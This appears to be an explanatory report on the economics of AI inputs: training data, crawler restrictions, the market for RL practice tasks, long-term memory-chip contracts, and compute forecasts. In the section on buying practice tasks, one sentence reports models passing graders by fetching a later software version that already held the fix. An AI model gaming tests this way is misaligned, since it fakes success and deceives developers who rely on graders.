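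Developers can also choose their text more carefully. The open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with about 1% as many parameters, which Stanford HAI credits to careful data selection. But on one mathematics exam, Olmo 3 scored 78%, while the leading commercial models in Stanford HAI's chart scored 91–96%.

There is less evidence about images and video. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that online images hold the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens and online video 1,350 trillion, which they considered too little to prevent a shortage. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give a range of 1,000 to 10,000 trillion for video. They point out that a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph of text, so developers need new techniques to learn much from video.

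### Buying practice tasks

In reinforcement learning, the developer gives a model a task and an automatic grader, the model tries the task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the successful attempts. Fixing a bug makes a good task because the repaired program either passes its tests or fails them. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing, so buyers of tasks often want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The grader also has to be hard to fool. Models have passed tests by looking up a later version of the software that already contained the fix.

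Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the companies that sell such tasks. Some of the prices come from SemiAnalysis, which also found that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites.

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Practice copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
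| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

The computing needed to train on a task often costs more than the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 0.5 million × $15 per million = $480

If a developer uses a task in five training runs, the computing costs $2,400 in total. Suppose the developer buys 1,000 tasks at $200 each and 30% of them have faulty graders. It wastes $720,000 of computing on the faulty ones, so it would do better to pay $800 each for 1,000 tasks that work, which costs $600,000 more. Mechanize sells such tasks and benefits if buyers pay for quality, but the logic holds even if computing is cheaper.

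Sellers told Barber and Denain that finding experts to write tasks was fairly easy, and that the main limit on growth was managing them and checking their work. Companies can therefore make more tasks, but only as fast as they can organise people to write them.

The high price of exclusive tasks is odd, since tasks cost almost nothing to copy. A seller that charges four or five times the usual price for exclusivity earns about as much as it would from four or five ordinary customers. The buyer is paying to keep the tasks from its rivals, which then have to commission similar ones.

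### Which websites refuse

Most text for training comes from web crawlers, programs that visit sites and copy their pages. Site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what to leave alone. The file has no legal force by itself, but the major search engines obey it. Many sites also have terms of service, which are legal agreements that crawlers usually ignore.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, examined both in *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). The group studied about 14,000 sites from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of web text that developers widely use. These were the 3,950 sites that supplied the most text and a random sample of 10,000 others. The researchers used an internet archive's monthly copies of each site's rules from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if its robots.txt completely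 blocked at least one of seven organisations: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and two non-profit archives.

The restricted share of text in the three collections rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from less than 3% to 20–33% in a year, and for news sites it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted a further group of sites and covered about 45% of the text in C4. Part of the sudden rise came from OpenAI and Google introducing separately named AI crawlers in 2023, which sites could block without disappearing from search results.

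Sites that blocked OpenAI's crawlers supplied 25.9% of the text from C4's largest sources, compared with 13.3% for sites that blocked Anthropic's, 4.1% for Meta's and 1.0% for Google's search crawler. Site owners have to name each crawler they want to block, and many probably did not know the full list. About 4.5% of sites blocked Anthropic crawlers that, according to Anthropic, do not exist, but did not block the real one.

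These figures measure lost permission, not lost text. A developer that already holds a copy of C4, which dates from April 2019, keeps it whatever a site's owner does later. New restrictions mainly take away recent material, especially news. New web text is also becoming less useful as a replacement because AI has written more than half of newly published articles since January 2025, according to a study by the firm Graphite that Stanford HAI cites.

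### The cost of asking everyone

Some owners who block crawlers would accept a modest payment, but arranging it can cost more than the text is worth. Suppose a developer would gain $3,000 from a small site's archive, and the owner would sell for $1,000. If legal fees total $5,000, the two sides will not make a deal. Across 100,000 such sites, $200 million in possible gains is lost, even though a developer's use of the text would not have left less of it for anyone else.

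Separate owners can also set prices that leave them all worse off, a problem the economist Augustin Cournot analysed in 1838. Suppose nine hospitals each hold one part of a set of medical records that is useless unless complete. A hundred developers would take the full set if it were free, and one drops out for every $1,000 added to the total price. Each hospital does best by charging $10,000 given what the others charge, so the set costs $90,000, ten developers buy it and the hospitals share $900,000. If one body sold the set for $50,000, 50 developers would buy it and the hospitals would share $2.5 million. This is a coordination failure in the looser sense, because each hospital would still be tempted to raise its own price and they would need a binding agreement to keep the total at $50,000. Ordinary web text is less vulnerable to this pricing problem because a developer can replace one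 news archive with another, so bargaining costs matter more there.

Large owners can avoid those costs by dealing directly. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon for training in May 2025, and Meta was reportedly in similar talks with news organisations by the middle of that year. Bristol Myers Squibb and other drug companies have made their own arrangements to get better data for AI.

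American judges have meanwhile reduced developers' need to get permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train without the authors' permission on books it had bought and scanned, but that fair use did not cover its library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but wrote that authors with better evidence of lost sales would often win. Neither ruling binds other courts. If Alsup's reasoning survives, a developer can buy second-hand books instead of negotiating with each author, but it has no equivalent option for a website that blocks its crawler.

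Collective schemes are meant to make bargaining cheaper. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges them per visit. In September, Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers backed Really Simple Licensing, a standard for putting prices and conditions into robots.txt, along with a collective that negotiates for its members as music-rights societies do. Such a scheme could save small sites the cost of lawyers. But it raises money only if developers agree to pay, and developers that expect to win in court have less reason to.

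Some owners would refuse under any scheme. A news publisher may expect a chatbot to take its readers, and a company with valuable private records may not want to teach a competitor. Will DePue's *A Stargate for Data* urged AI developers to collect such records on a huge scale, and a reader replied that selling them would often be against the owners' interests. Easier bargaining does not resolve such conflicts.

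### Who is short of data

AI as a whole has kept advancing. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the shortage of good internet text made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. The claim that progress was slower is a judgement, since nobody can observe how 2025 would have gone with more good text.

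Spending gives a rough indication of whether data is the main constraint. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues noted that the leading developers spent far more on computing than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. That reversal has not happened. DePue puts data suppliers' sales at about $7 billion a year, roughly 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. This excludes developers' own data teams. Low spending could also mean that suppliers cannot expand quickly, as Barber and Denain's interviewees suggest, and DePue expects sales to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. But companies that were short mainly of data would have little reason to pay for memory production lines.

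Shortages are easier to see in particular fields. Forethought separates the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage, meaning whether it includes a skill at all. Programmers have published a great deal of code, along with tests that check it, while accountants and lawyers mostly keep their working files private. Coverage is a plausible reason why models are better at some skills than others. DePue thinks models would "surely" be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good data. That goes too far, because a court filing has no equivalent of a test suite, and more examples would not supply one.

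Fewer sites block smaller developers' crawlers, and these developers can buy non-exclusive tasks at the ordinary price. But they cannot spend as much as Anthropic, which reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on practice environments, and many of them rely on Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Sites supplying 13.3% of the text from C4's largest sources now block Common Crawl's crawler, often to keep AI companies from getting their pages through the archive. More than 10,000 research articles have cited the archive, many in fields unrelated to AI.

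## Whether contracts and public money can coordinate investment

A memory maker that fears a new factory will sit idle is more likely to build it if customers promise to pay for the chips even if they stop needing them. In 2026 the three largest memory makers began selling much of their output on roughly those terms. No slump has tested these contracts yet, but the results of some earlier attempts by companies and governments to coordinate investment are known.

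### How a long-term agreement moves risk

Memory buyers have usually agreed prices and quantities a few months ahead, which leaves the maker with nearly all the risk of a plant that takes years to build and pay off. A long-term agreement, a supply contract of several years, moves part of that risk to the customer through four terms:

1. The customer commits to buying a fixed volume each year.
2. The customer has to pay for that volume whether or not it takes the chips, an arrangement known as take-or-pay.
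3. The price can change, but only between an agreed floor and an agreed ceiling.
4. The customer hands over a deposit, which the maker can draw on if the customer fails to pay.

Suppose a plant makes 100 chips. Each costs 4 to produce and has to bring in another 6 to pay for the plant. A chip sells for 15 in a boom and 5 in a glut, so without a contract the maker gains 500 in a boom and loses 500 in a glut. Now suppose customers commit to 60 of the chips, with a floor of 10 and a ceiling of 12:

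boom = 60 × (12 − 10) + 40 × (15 − 10) = 320

glut = 60 × (10 − 10) + 40 × (5 − 10) = −200

The maker now needs a 38% chance of a boom to break even, down from 50%. Its customers pay 180 less than the market price in a boom and 300 more in a glut. If booms and gluts are equally likely, customers pay an average of 60 more than the market price in return for a guaranteed supply.

| What happens | Who bears it under short contracts | Who bears it under a long-term agreement |
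|---|---|---|
| Customers need fewer chips | Maker | Customer, up to the agreed volume |
| Prices collapse | Maker | Maker down to the floor, customer below it |
| Prices soar | Customer | Customer up to the ceiling, maker above it |
| A customer goes bankrupt | Maker | Maker, less the deposit |

Take-or-pay contracts also make duplicate orders expensive. A buyer that promised to take the same memory chips from three makers would owe money to all three, so these contracts are much better evidence of demand than ordinary orders. But each contract binds only a maker and a customer, so it does not ensure that a power line or a packaging plant is ready when the chips arrive.

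### The agreements of 2026

Micron has published the most detail. On its June results call, transcribed in Earnings Whispers' *Micron Technology, Inc. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), it announced 16 agreements covering about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND. Four were with very large customers, three with medium-sized ones, and the rest with smaller companies in the car industry. Most run to the end of 2030, though those with car companies generally last three years. Fourteen of the agreements together guarantee about $100 billion in sales at minimum volumes and prices.

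Customers also promised $22 billion in deposits and other commitments, about $18 billion in cash and the rest in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. By the end of September, these commitments had grown to $32 billion and guaranteed sales to about $150 billion, according to The Business Times' *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*.

Micron's chief business officer, Sumit Sadana, told analysts that no clause lets a customer exit its contract. In AllMind AI's *Q3 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*, he says the two sides negotiate the price every quarter within the price band, and that newer products carry a premium. Micron returns the deposit on a fixed schedule, mostly in the second half of the term. If a customer doesn't buy what it promised, Micron can return less of the deposit and still pursue the customer for what it still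 owes.

Samsung and SK hynix use similar terms, as 박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, describes.

| Maker | Customers or agreements | Share of output | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | 16 agreements by the end of July, more since | Aims for half of revenue or more | Take-or-pay, price bands on the largest deals, deposits |
| Samsung | 10 large customers, with 10 more negotiating | Aims for 60–70% of capacity through 2030 | Five years, extended by a year each year; advance payments; price floors on standard products |
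| SK hynix | 14 large customers | More than half of 2027 and 2028 capacity | Usually five years; price ranges and deposits that vary by customer |

Korea JoongAng Daily reported Samsung's count in *Samsung's record $80.4B Q3 profit fails to impress investors* and SK hynix's in an article on SK hynix's October results. Kioxia, a Japanese NAND maker, wants to sell half of its 2028 output this way.

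SK hynix says it is effectively sold out through 2029, but 박 (2026) points out in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판* that this claim counts purchases customers are still discussing as well as signed agreements. The company considers those discussions very likely to become orders, though the customers could still change their minds without paying anything.

### Whether customers would pay in a slump

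Micron has not published its floor prices. It says only that they would give it gross margins well above the peak of any past cycle. On the June call, Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen put the earlier peak at just over 60% and calculated that this would imply a floor of about $700 for a server memory module then selling for about $1,500. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, replied that margins at the floor would be well above the old highs, so the real floor should be somewhat higher than $700.

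A rough check gives a similar result. Micron said the agreements covered about 25% of its revenue, and it forecast revenue of $50 billion for the next quarter. At that rate the agreements would bring in about $225 billion by the end of 2030. The guaranteed minimum of $100 billion is 44% of that, so prices could fall by about half before the floors took effect. The contracts protect Micron from losses like its $5.3 billion loss in 2023, but its profit could still fall very far.

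The contracts also cover less of Micron's spending than the headline figures suggest. Spread over the remaining four and a quarter years, $150 billion is about $35 billion a year, or 16% of Micron's latest quarterly revenue, annualized. Micron expects to invest about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second, so its investment still depends heavily on sales that nobody has guaranteed.

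Even guaranteed sales depend on customers honoring their contracts. Suppose a customer still has to buy $10 billion of memory at the floor price, and the maker holds a $3 billion deposit. If the same memory falls to $6.5 billion on the open market, the customer saves $3.5 billion by leaving the contract and loses the $3 billion deposit. If the deposit were all it could lose, the customer would leave whenever the market price fell more than 30% below the floor price.

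Goldman Sachs made a fuller version of this calculation for the South Korean makers, assuming that customers pay 30% up front. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts to weather expected chip demand* (2026) reports that prices over the next two years would have to be 32–51% below the bank's forecasts for Samsung's customers to gain by leaving, and 38–54% below for SK hynix's. DRAM prices fell by more than half in the slumps of 2018–19 and 2022–23, so falls of that size are quite possible. But the bank also estimated that if prices were 60% below its forecasts and half of the contract customers left, revenue from ordinary DRAM in 2028 would still be 55% higher for Samsung and 49% higher for SK hynix than without the agreements.

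Micron's deposits equal about 21% of the guaranteed sales, less than the 30% in that calculation, but its customers remain liable for everything they promised. Enforcing those promises would mean suing companies that Micron hopes to supply for decades, so a slump would probably lead to renegotiation.

Earlier long-term deals failed to smooth the memory cycle because electronics makers could easily switch suppliers, according to CNA's *Micron joins rivals pitching AI deals as cure for memory's boom-bust cycle*. The article quotes Ben Barringer of the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot, who says that in the pessimistic case "these contracts only hold while supply remains tight". The new deals differ mainly in requiring large deposits. Deposits would matter most with AI developers that depend on investors' money, because those customers might be unable to pay in a slump, whatever their contracts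 require.

### What is left for everyone else

Buyers without contracts bear most of any shortfall. Suppose contracts reserve 60 of the 100 chips a factory makes, and a production problem cuts output to 90. If contract customers receive their full 60, the other buyers get 30 chips instead of 40, so a 10% fall in output cuts their supply by 25%.

Micron's Sadana warned that in the next shortage, customers who prefer to buy when prices suit them "may not be able to get much allocation at that time" (International Business Times, *Micron Warns Customers Who Skip Long-Term Chip Contracts Risk Losing Future Memory*). The warning gives hesitant buyers a reason to sign long-term contracts, and each contract leaves less memory for those without one, which strengthens their reason to sign. Long-term commitments can spread quickly this way, but the pressure can also push buyers to promise to take more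 than they expect to need.

Smaller companies aren't shut out altogether. Micron has signed agreements with suppliers to carmakers, including Denso, Hyundai Mobis and Visteon. It also keeps its share of the HBM market close to its share of all DRAM so that it can continue serving other customers, who account for almost 40% of its revenue. But those customers pay high prices. In the quarter to May, Micron's gross margin was 87% in its phone and PC business, compared with 83% in its cloud memory business.

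Samsung's chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter, while its phone and network businesses lost 0.6 trillion won because of component costs (Mathur, 2026, *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns*). Apple has reportedly begun testing memory from ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese state-backed maker. If large buyers outside AI turn to new suppliers, the contracts may indirectly add capacity by giving those suppliers customers.

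### New factories or only higher prices

So far customers have mostly paid more for about the same amount of memory. In the quarter to May, Micron's DRAM revenue rose 67% from the previous quarter. Its prices rose a little over 60%, and shipments rose only a few per cent.

Investment has grown more slowly than sales. Micron's accounts (2026) show that it spent $19.6 billion on plant and equipment in the nine months to May, up from $10.2 billion a year earlier. As a share of revenue, its spending fell from 39% to 25%. Samsung has raised its chip investment by 62% this year, to 76.8 trillion won, according to Mediafax's *Samsung avertizează că deficitul de cipuri AI se va agrava* (2026). SK hynix plans a significant increase in 2027.

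The agreements have probably had some effect on these plans. Mehrotra said better knowledge of demand through the end of the decade supported Micron's decision to spend more than planned in 2027. Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) reports that most of the extra money is for construction, mainly to make clean rooms available in late 2028 and after. Micron's first new Idaho fab should produce wafers in mid-2027, but construction began before the company announced any of the agreements. Any supply resulting from the contracts is therefore at least two years away. Very high prices would also have encouraged Micron to build, and nobody can observe how much it would have spent without the contracts.

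SK hynix remains cautious about expanding even after selling half its output. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that it will build the shells of new fabs early, open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. This lets the company respond sooner if demand holds up, but it has not promised to fill the shells and can still stop.

A lack of money isn't holding the makers back. SK hynix is returning about 100 trillion won to its shareholders for 2026, and Micron intends over time to return all the cash it doesn't need. Micron can spend the $18 billion in cash its customers put up but eventually has to give it back, so the deposits mainly secure the customers' promises.

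The physical limits also remain. Micron lists long construction times, a shortage of skilled tradespeople, permits and energy supply as obstacles to new fabs. SK hynix's managers added in October that "more fabs does not mean more supply" in equal measure, as reported by 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, because advanced memory needs more work per wafer and each new generation of equipment adds fewer bits. (The words are a translation.)

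### Three rivals invest in a toolmaker

In 2012 chipmakers went beyond contracts and bought shares in a supplier, the Dutch company ASML. It was developing extreme ultraviolet lithography for the finest circuits, along with machines for wafers 450 millimetres across instead of 300. Both projects were expensive and risky, and much of the benefit would go to the chipmakers that used the technology. ASML therefore offered its customers up to 25% of its shares in return for help with the research.

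| Customer | Stake in ASML | Price of the shares | Research funding over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2.5 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | €276 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |

ASML passed the money from the shares it sold to three customers on to its other shareholders, so only the €1.38 billion of research funding paid for development. The shares let the customers keep some of the gains from helping ASML succeed that would otherwise have gone to its other owners. The customers got no exclusive right to the machines, so rivals could benefit from development they hadn't funded. The arrangement made this easier to accept because all three customers had contributed, and rivals would still have to pay full price for the machines.

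The programme produced extreme ultraviolet machines, later than planned, but not machines for 450-millimetre wafers. Intel had hoped its money would bring both technologies forward by as much as two years. Samsung and TSMC began making chips in volume with extreme ultraviolet machines in 2018 and 2019, and every advanced AI chip now depends on them. ASML paused work on 450-millimetre wafers at the end of 2013 because its customers could not agree on when they would need them. Intel paid the most but didn't sell chips made with extreme ultraviolet machines until 2023, so for a long time it gained the least from them.

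It is hard to know how much the investment sped up the result, because ASML had already been working on the technology for years. The larger-wafer project stopped when the customers' plans diverged, even though shared funding covered the cost of the research. The funding also didn't create a competitor to ASML, which remains the only maker of these machines. Memory makers now sign multi-year agreements with ASML to secure their place in the queue, as Micron did this year.

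### Power lines before wind farms

Texas faced a problem much closer to the two-firm investment game. Its best wind was in the west and its cities were in the east. A wind farm takes a year or two to build, and a long transmission line takes about five years. Lenders would not finance wind farms without lines, and regulators had trouble justifying lines to places without wind farms.

In 2005 the Texas legislature told its utility commission to choose areas with good wind and have companies build transmission lines to them before all the wind farms existed. The commission looked for evidence that developers were serious, such as land leases and signed connection agreements, and approved a plan in 2008. By early 2014 the companies had finished almost all of the plan's roughly 3,600 miles of high-voltage lines, enough for around 18.5 GW of wind power. The lines cost about $7 billion, compared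 with an estimate of $4.9 billion, and electricity customers across most of the state paid for them through their bills.

Texas's wind capacity then grew from about 12 GW at the end of 2013 to more than 30 GW at the end of 2020. In 2009, the grid operator had turned away 17% of the wind power that farms could have produced because the lines were full. By 2014 this had fallen to 0.5%. Federal tax credits and cheaper turbines also encouraged the growth. Congestion eventually returned, and by 2022 the operator was again turning away about 5%.

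Texas solved its standoff over power lines for wind farms by spreading the risk of unused lines across millions of customers, who each paid a little. The public could accept this partly because it expected cheaper electricity, and the regulator could judge the risk because the location of the wind was fixed. A data-centre developer, however, can choose another state. If a utility builds a line for a cluster of data centres that never arrives, households are left paying for it, which is why American grid operators now want to charge large users for their own upgrades. The Texas method suits a shared corridor with many possible users better than a line to one campus.

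### Suppliers that pay their customers

Suppliers can also support their buyers financially. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installed up to 6 GW of AMD's chips and AMD's share price reached certain targets. In effect AMD offered a discount in shares that is worth most if the plan succeeds. Nvidia has also supported AI developers that are its customers. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) describes discussion in the memory industry of financial help for AI customers, which could protect the orders of the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix but would expose them to the customers' investment risks.

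Suppliers' investments in AI developers help when a developer has good prospects but little cash. Critics call these deals circular because the supplier's money returns to it as sales. Suppose a chip designer invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the designer's chips. The designer reports $10 billion of sales on chips that cost $4 billion to make. If the developer fails, the designer loses that $4 billion and its shares in the developer become worthless.

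The memory maker was paid its $2 billion and has lost nothing on that order, but it may have built a new plant expecting more orders. It would have been better off knowing that the final customer had paid with a supplier's money.

Take-or-pay contracts have the same weakness. Their value to the maker depends on customers being able to pay in a slump, which is when a developer that relies on suppliers for finance is most likely to run out of money. A contract with Microsoft or Google, which have large profits from other businesses, is therefore much better security than an identical one with a young AI company.

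### Owning the supplier

A company can avoid negotiating with a supplier by doing the work itself, but this doesn't always increase supply. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which weakens Nvidia's bargaining position, but they still need wafers from TSMC and memory from the same three companies. A data centre that installs its own gas turbines does add to the electricity supply, though it has to wait for the turbines to be delivered.

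Elon Musk's planned Terafab in Texas would go furthest, since a customer would own the fab. In the earlier example of a $20 billion fab, an independent owner needed a 67% chance of strong demand to break even. A customer that owned the fab and used all its chips would also collect the $12 billion that customers stood to gain, so it would need a 44% chance. If it used half the chips and sold the rest, it would need a 53% chance.

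Owning a fab therefore helps most when the owner can use its full capacity, and few companies need enough leading-edge chips to do that. Owning a fab also doesn't give a company manufacturing skill. A new fab has to wait for the same machines as every other fab, so for the next few years it may only divert equipment from TSMC or Samsung.

### Subsidies and public shareholdings

A government can pay a company to build when the benefit to others exceeds the company's own. In the fab example, a $6 billion grant would raise the owner's gain from $8 billion to $14 billion and reduce its possible loss from $16 billion to $10 billion. The owner would then build if the chance of strong demand were at least 42%. But the government can't easily tell whether the company would have built without the grant.

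Micron received $3.0 billion in government incentives in the nine months to May, equal to about 15% of what it spent on plant and equipment. It generated $45.7 billion of cash from its operations in the same period, so it doesn't need a grant to afford a fab. The American government awarded Micron up to $6.2 billion in 2024 under the CHIPS Act of 2022. The government's main aim under the act was to have more chip factories in the United States, and a subsidy can achieve that without increasing the world's supply of memory.

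Public money can also influence what companies do with their profits. Micron told investors that it would increase payments to shareholders from 9 December 2026, the second anniversary of its subsidy agreement, which suggests that the agreement's conditions had limited those payments. Such conditions might keep more money available for investment, but they don't oblige a company to build more than it wants to.

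In August 2025 the United States also became a shareholder in Intel, taking just under 10% for about $8.9 billion, all of which Intel had already been awarded under earlier programmes. The deal gave taxpayers a share of any recovery but brought Intel little new money. Intel's larger problem was a lack of outside customers for its most advanced factories. Nvidia bought $5 billion of Intel shares the following month and agreed to develop products with it, but did not commit to having Intel make Nvidia's AI chips. A government could go further and guarantee to buy a fab's output, as American military and space agencies did with early microchips. It would then bear the risk of a glut and have to decide how many chips the country needs.

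### Concentration and competition law

Long-term agreements tend to strengthen companies that are already large, because only rich customers can put up billions in deposits. The industry believes Samsung's first five big data-centre customers to sign are Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, according to 박's comparison of the three makers. The contracts also make it harder for a new memory maker to win customers. If buyers have promised to pay the existing three for most of what they need until 2030, they save nothing by switching, even to a cheaper rival.

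Price floors could have a similar effect among the existing makers. In a glut, a maker normally gains customers by cutting its price, but it gains fewer if most buyers have already committed to purchases elsewhere. No public evidence suggests that the three makers have agreed on terms with one another, and they may simply be responding to the same shortage. Regulators still have reason to watch, because Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million.

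Competition law also limits the most direct remedy for coordination failure, in which rivals decide together how much to build. Four hyperscalers that jointly planned the world's memory capacity would reveal their expansion plans to one another and could easily use the arrangement to restrain competition. Each could instead make its own deal with the supplier, as ASML's customers did. American law also gives joint factories some protection, because partners that notify the authorities of a production venture can limit any antitrust damages they owe to the actual harm, instead of three times that amount. This protection requires the main factories to be in the United States, so it would not cover a venture to build memory fabs in South Korea, where Samsung and SK hynix do most of their manufacturing.

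## How much infrastructure shortages slow AI progress

Memory makers are planning new factories based on their 2026 contracts, but the factories will add little supply before late 2028, so developers may face two more years of shortage. A developer short of chips can train a smaller model, run fewer research experiments or serve fewer users. A smaller training run produces a weaker model within months. Running fewer experiments weakens later models, because the developer finds fewer improvements to use in them. Serving fewer users brings in less revenue to spend on more chips.

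Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and serving users each take roughly a third of the power AI uses. In a shortage, developers can still protect their most important training runs, because those are a small part of the total. OpenAI spent only about 10% of its 2024 research computing on the runs behind released models and the rest on experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026). If a developer using 10 units of computing for its final run and 90 for experiments lost 20 units, it could leave the final run alone and cut experiments by 22%. The model it released that year would be as large as planned, and any loss of progress would appear in later models.

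Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for chips, and more chips lead to better models. A developer that turns customers away therefore slows its own research a year or two later.

### Room to take a larger share

Leading developers' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips as long as they can take chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's main AI lab together had less than half of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta own about a third of the total, but they use much of it to serve cloud customers and to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

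OpenAI's share of the AI computing power already running was 10–15%. It had disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 GW, which Epoch AI converted into the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million, but buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11% of them; if it takes six months, the figures are about 12 million and 14%.

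OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's tripled that year. If a group of developers keeps growing at OpenAI's rate, its share rises by a third each year:

share after t years = starting share × (4/3)^t

The two largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had 15–20%. Starting from 20%, they would have about 84% after five years. The table shows how long it would take to reach 80% under different assumptions. The 45% is an illustrative figure for the five largest developers.

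| Starting share | World supply triples each year | World supply grows 2.5-fold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (two largest) | 4.8 years | 2.9 years |
| 45% (five largest) | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |

The room is therefore likely to run out between 2027 and 2030. It may run out sooner, because cloud companies have already committed much of the remaining capacity to other customers under long contracts. Some large deals also only move chips among the five. For example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second site. This gives Anthropic more compute but doesn't change the group's combined share.

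While the largest AI developers still have room to grow, most of the shortage falls on other users of AI chips, including smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and researchers who use AI in biology and robotics. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause.

Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's computing power, they can grow only as fast as the total supply. A developer needs 3.3 years to multiply its computing power by 100 if it grows fourfold a year, and 4.2 years if it grows threefold. Keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling the world's AI capital spending every year. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, so three doublings would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of the world's present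 output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Computing power would still grow if spending stayed flat, because developers would add new and better chips every year.

### Why building faster costs more

Doubling a budget does not double the number of chips if every supplier is already working flat out. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a mathematical model of AI investment and the world economy, includes a rule for this. It makes the cost of each unit of new computing power depend on how much the world adds relative to what it already has. In a simplified form, buyers pay the ordinary price multiplied by

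((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ·a·x)

Here x is the amount added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, a sets how soon the extra cost appears, and χ (the Greek letter chi) sets how steeply it rises. Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2. With a = 1 and χ = 3, chosen here for illustration:

| Growth in one year | x | Price multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much again | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Double | 1 | 2.3 |
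| Quadruple | 3 | 7 |

Suppose the existing stock would cost $1 trillion to replace at ordinary prices. Quadrupling it in one year would mean adding $3 trillion worth at seven times the ordinary price, for $21 trillion. Doubling it in each of two years would cost $2.3 trillion and then $4.7 trillion, for a total of $7 trillion, or one-third as much.

The rule affects the model's forecasts by changing when investment happens. In *GATE*, a single planner sets investment for the whole economy to make people as well off as possible over time. When building quickly is expensive, the planner spreads construction over more years, so computing power grows more slowly than it would at constant prices and AI takes over tasks later. The model also assumes that the stock of AI hardware loses about 30% of its capacity a year to breakdowns and obsolescence, so part of each year's building only replaces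 old chips.

The model's single planner builds gradually even though it has no one to coordinate with, so slow growth in the supply of chips is weak evidence of coordination failure on its own. Users of the model can add other causes. They can make the planner uncertain about how much computing AI will need to automate work, which tends to reduce investment, as it does for cautious chipmakers. They can also have investors ignore part of the benefit their research brings to others.

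How much the rule delays progress depends on a and χ, and there is little evidence for their values. Epoch AI argues that the curve is steep because equipment is scarce and fabs take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. TSMC's chairman now puts construction time at two to three years.

### Forecasts of training to 2030

In a 2025 white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI forecast that the computation used for the largest training runs would keep growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030. The power they draw would grow more slowly, because chips become about 40% more efficient each year and developers let runs last a little longer. If computation grows 4.5-fold and runs lengthen by 15%, power grows by

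4.5 ÷ (1.40 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8 times a year

Epoch AI forecast that the power needed for the largest training run would grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, reaching 4–16 GW in 2030. It did not model whether suppliers could provide that much power.

Developers have published little about their training runs since 2024, so outsiders can check Epoch AI's forecast only indirectly. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of 2.3 times a year, close to the bottom of the forecast range. OpenAI's total capacity tripled in 2025, but that figure covers all the company's work, not only training. So far, hardware at the largest sites has grown about as fast as Epoch AI expected.

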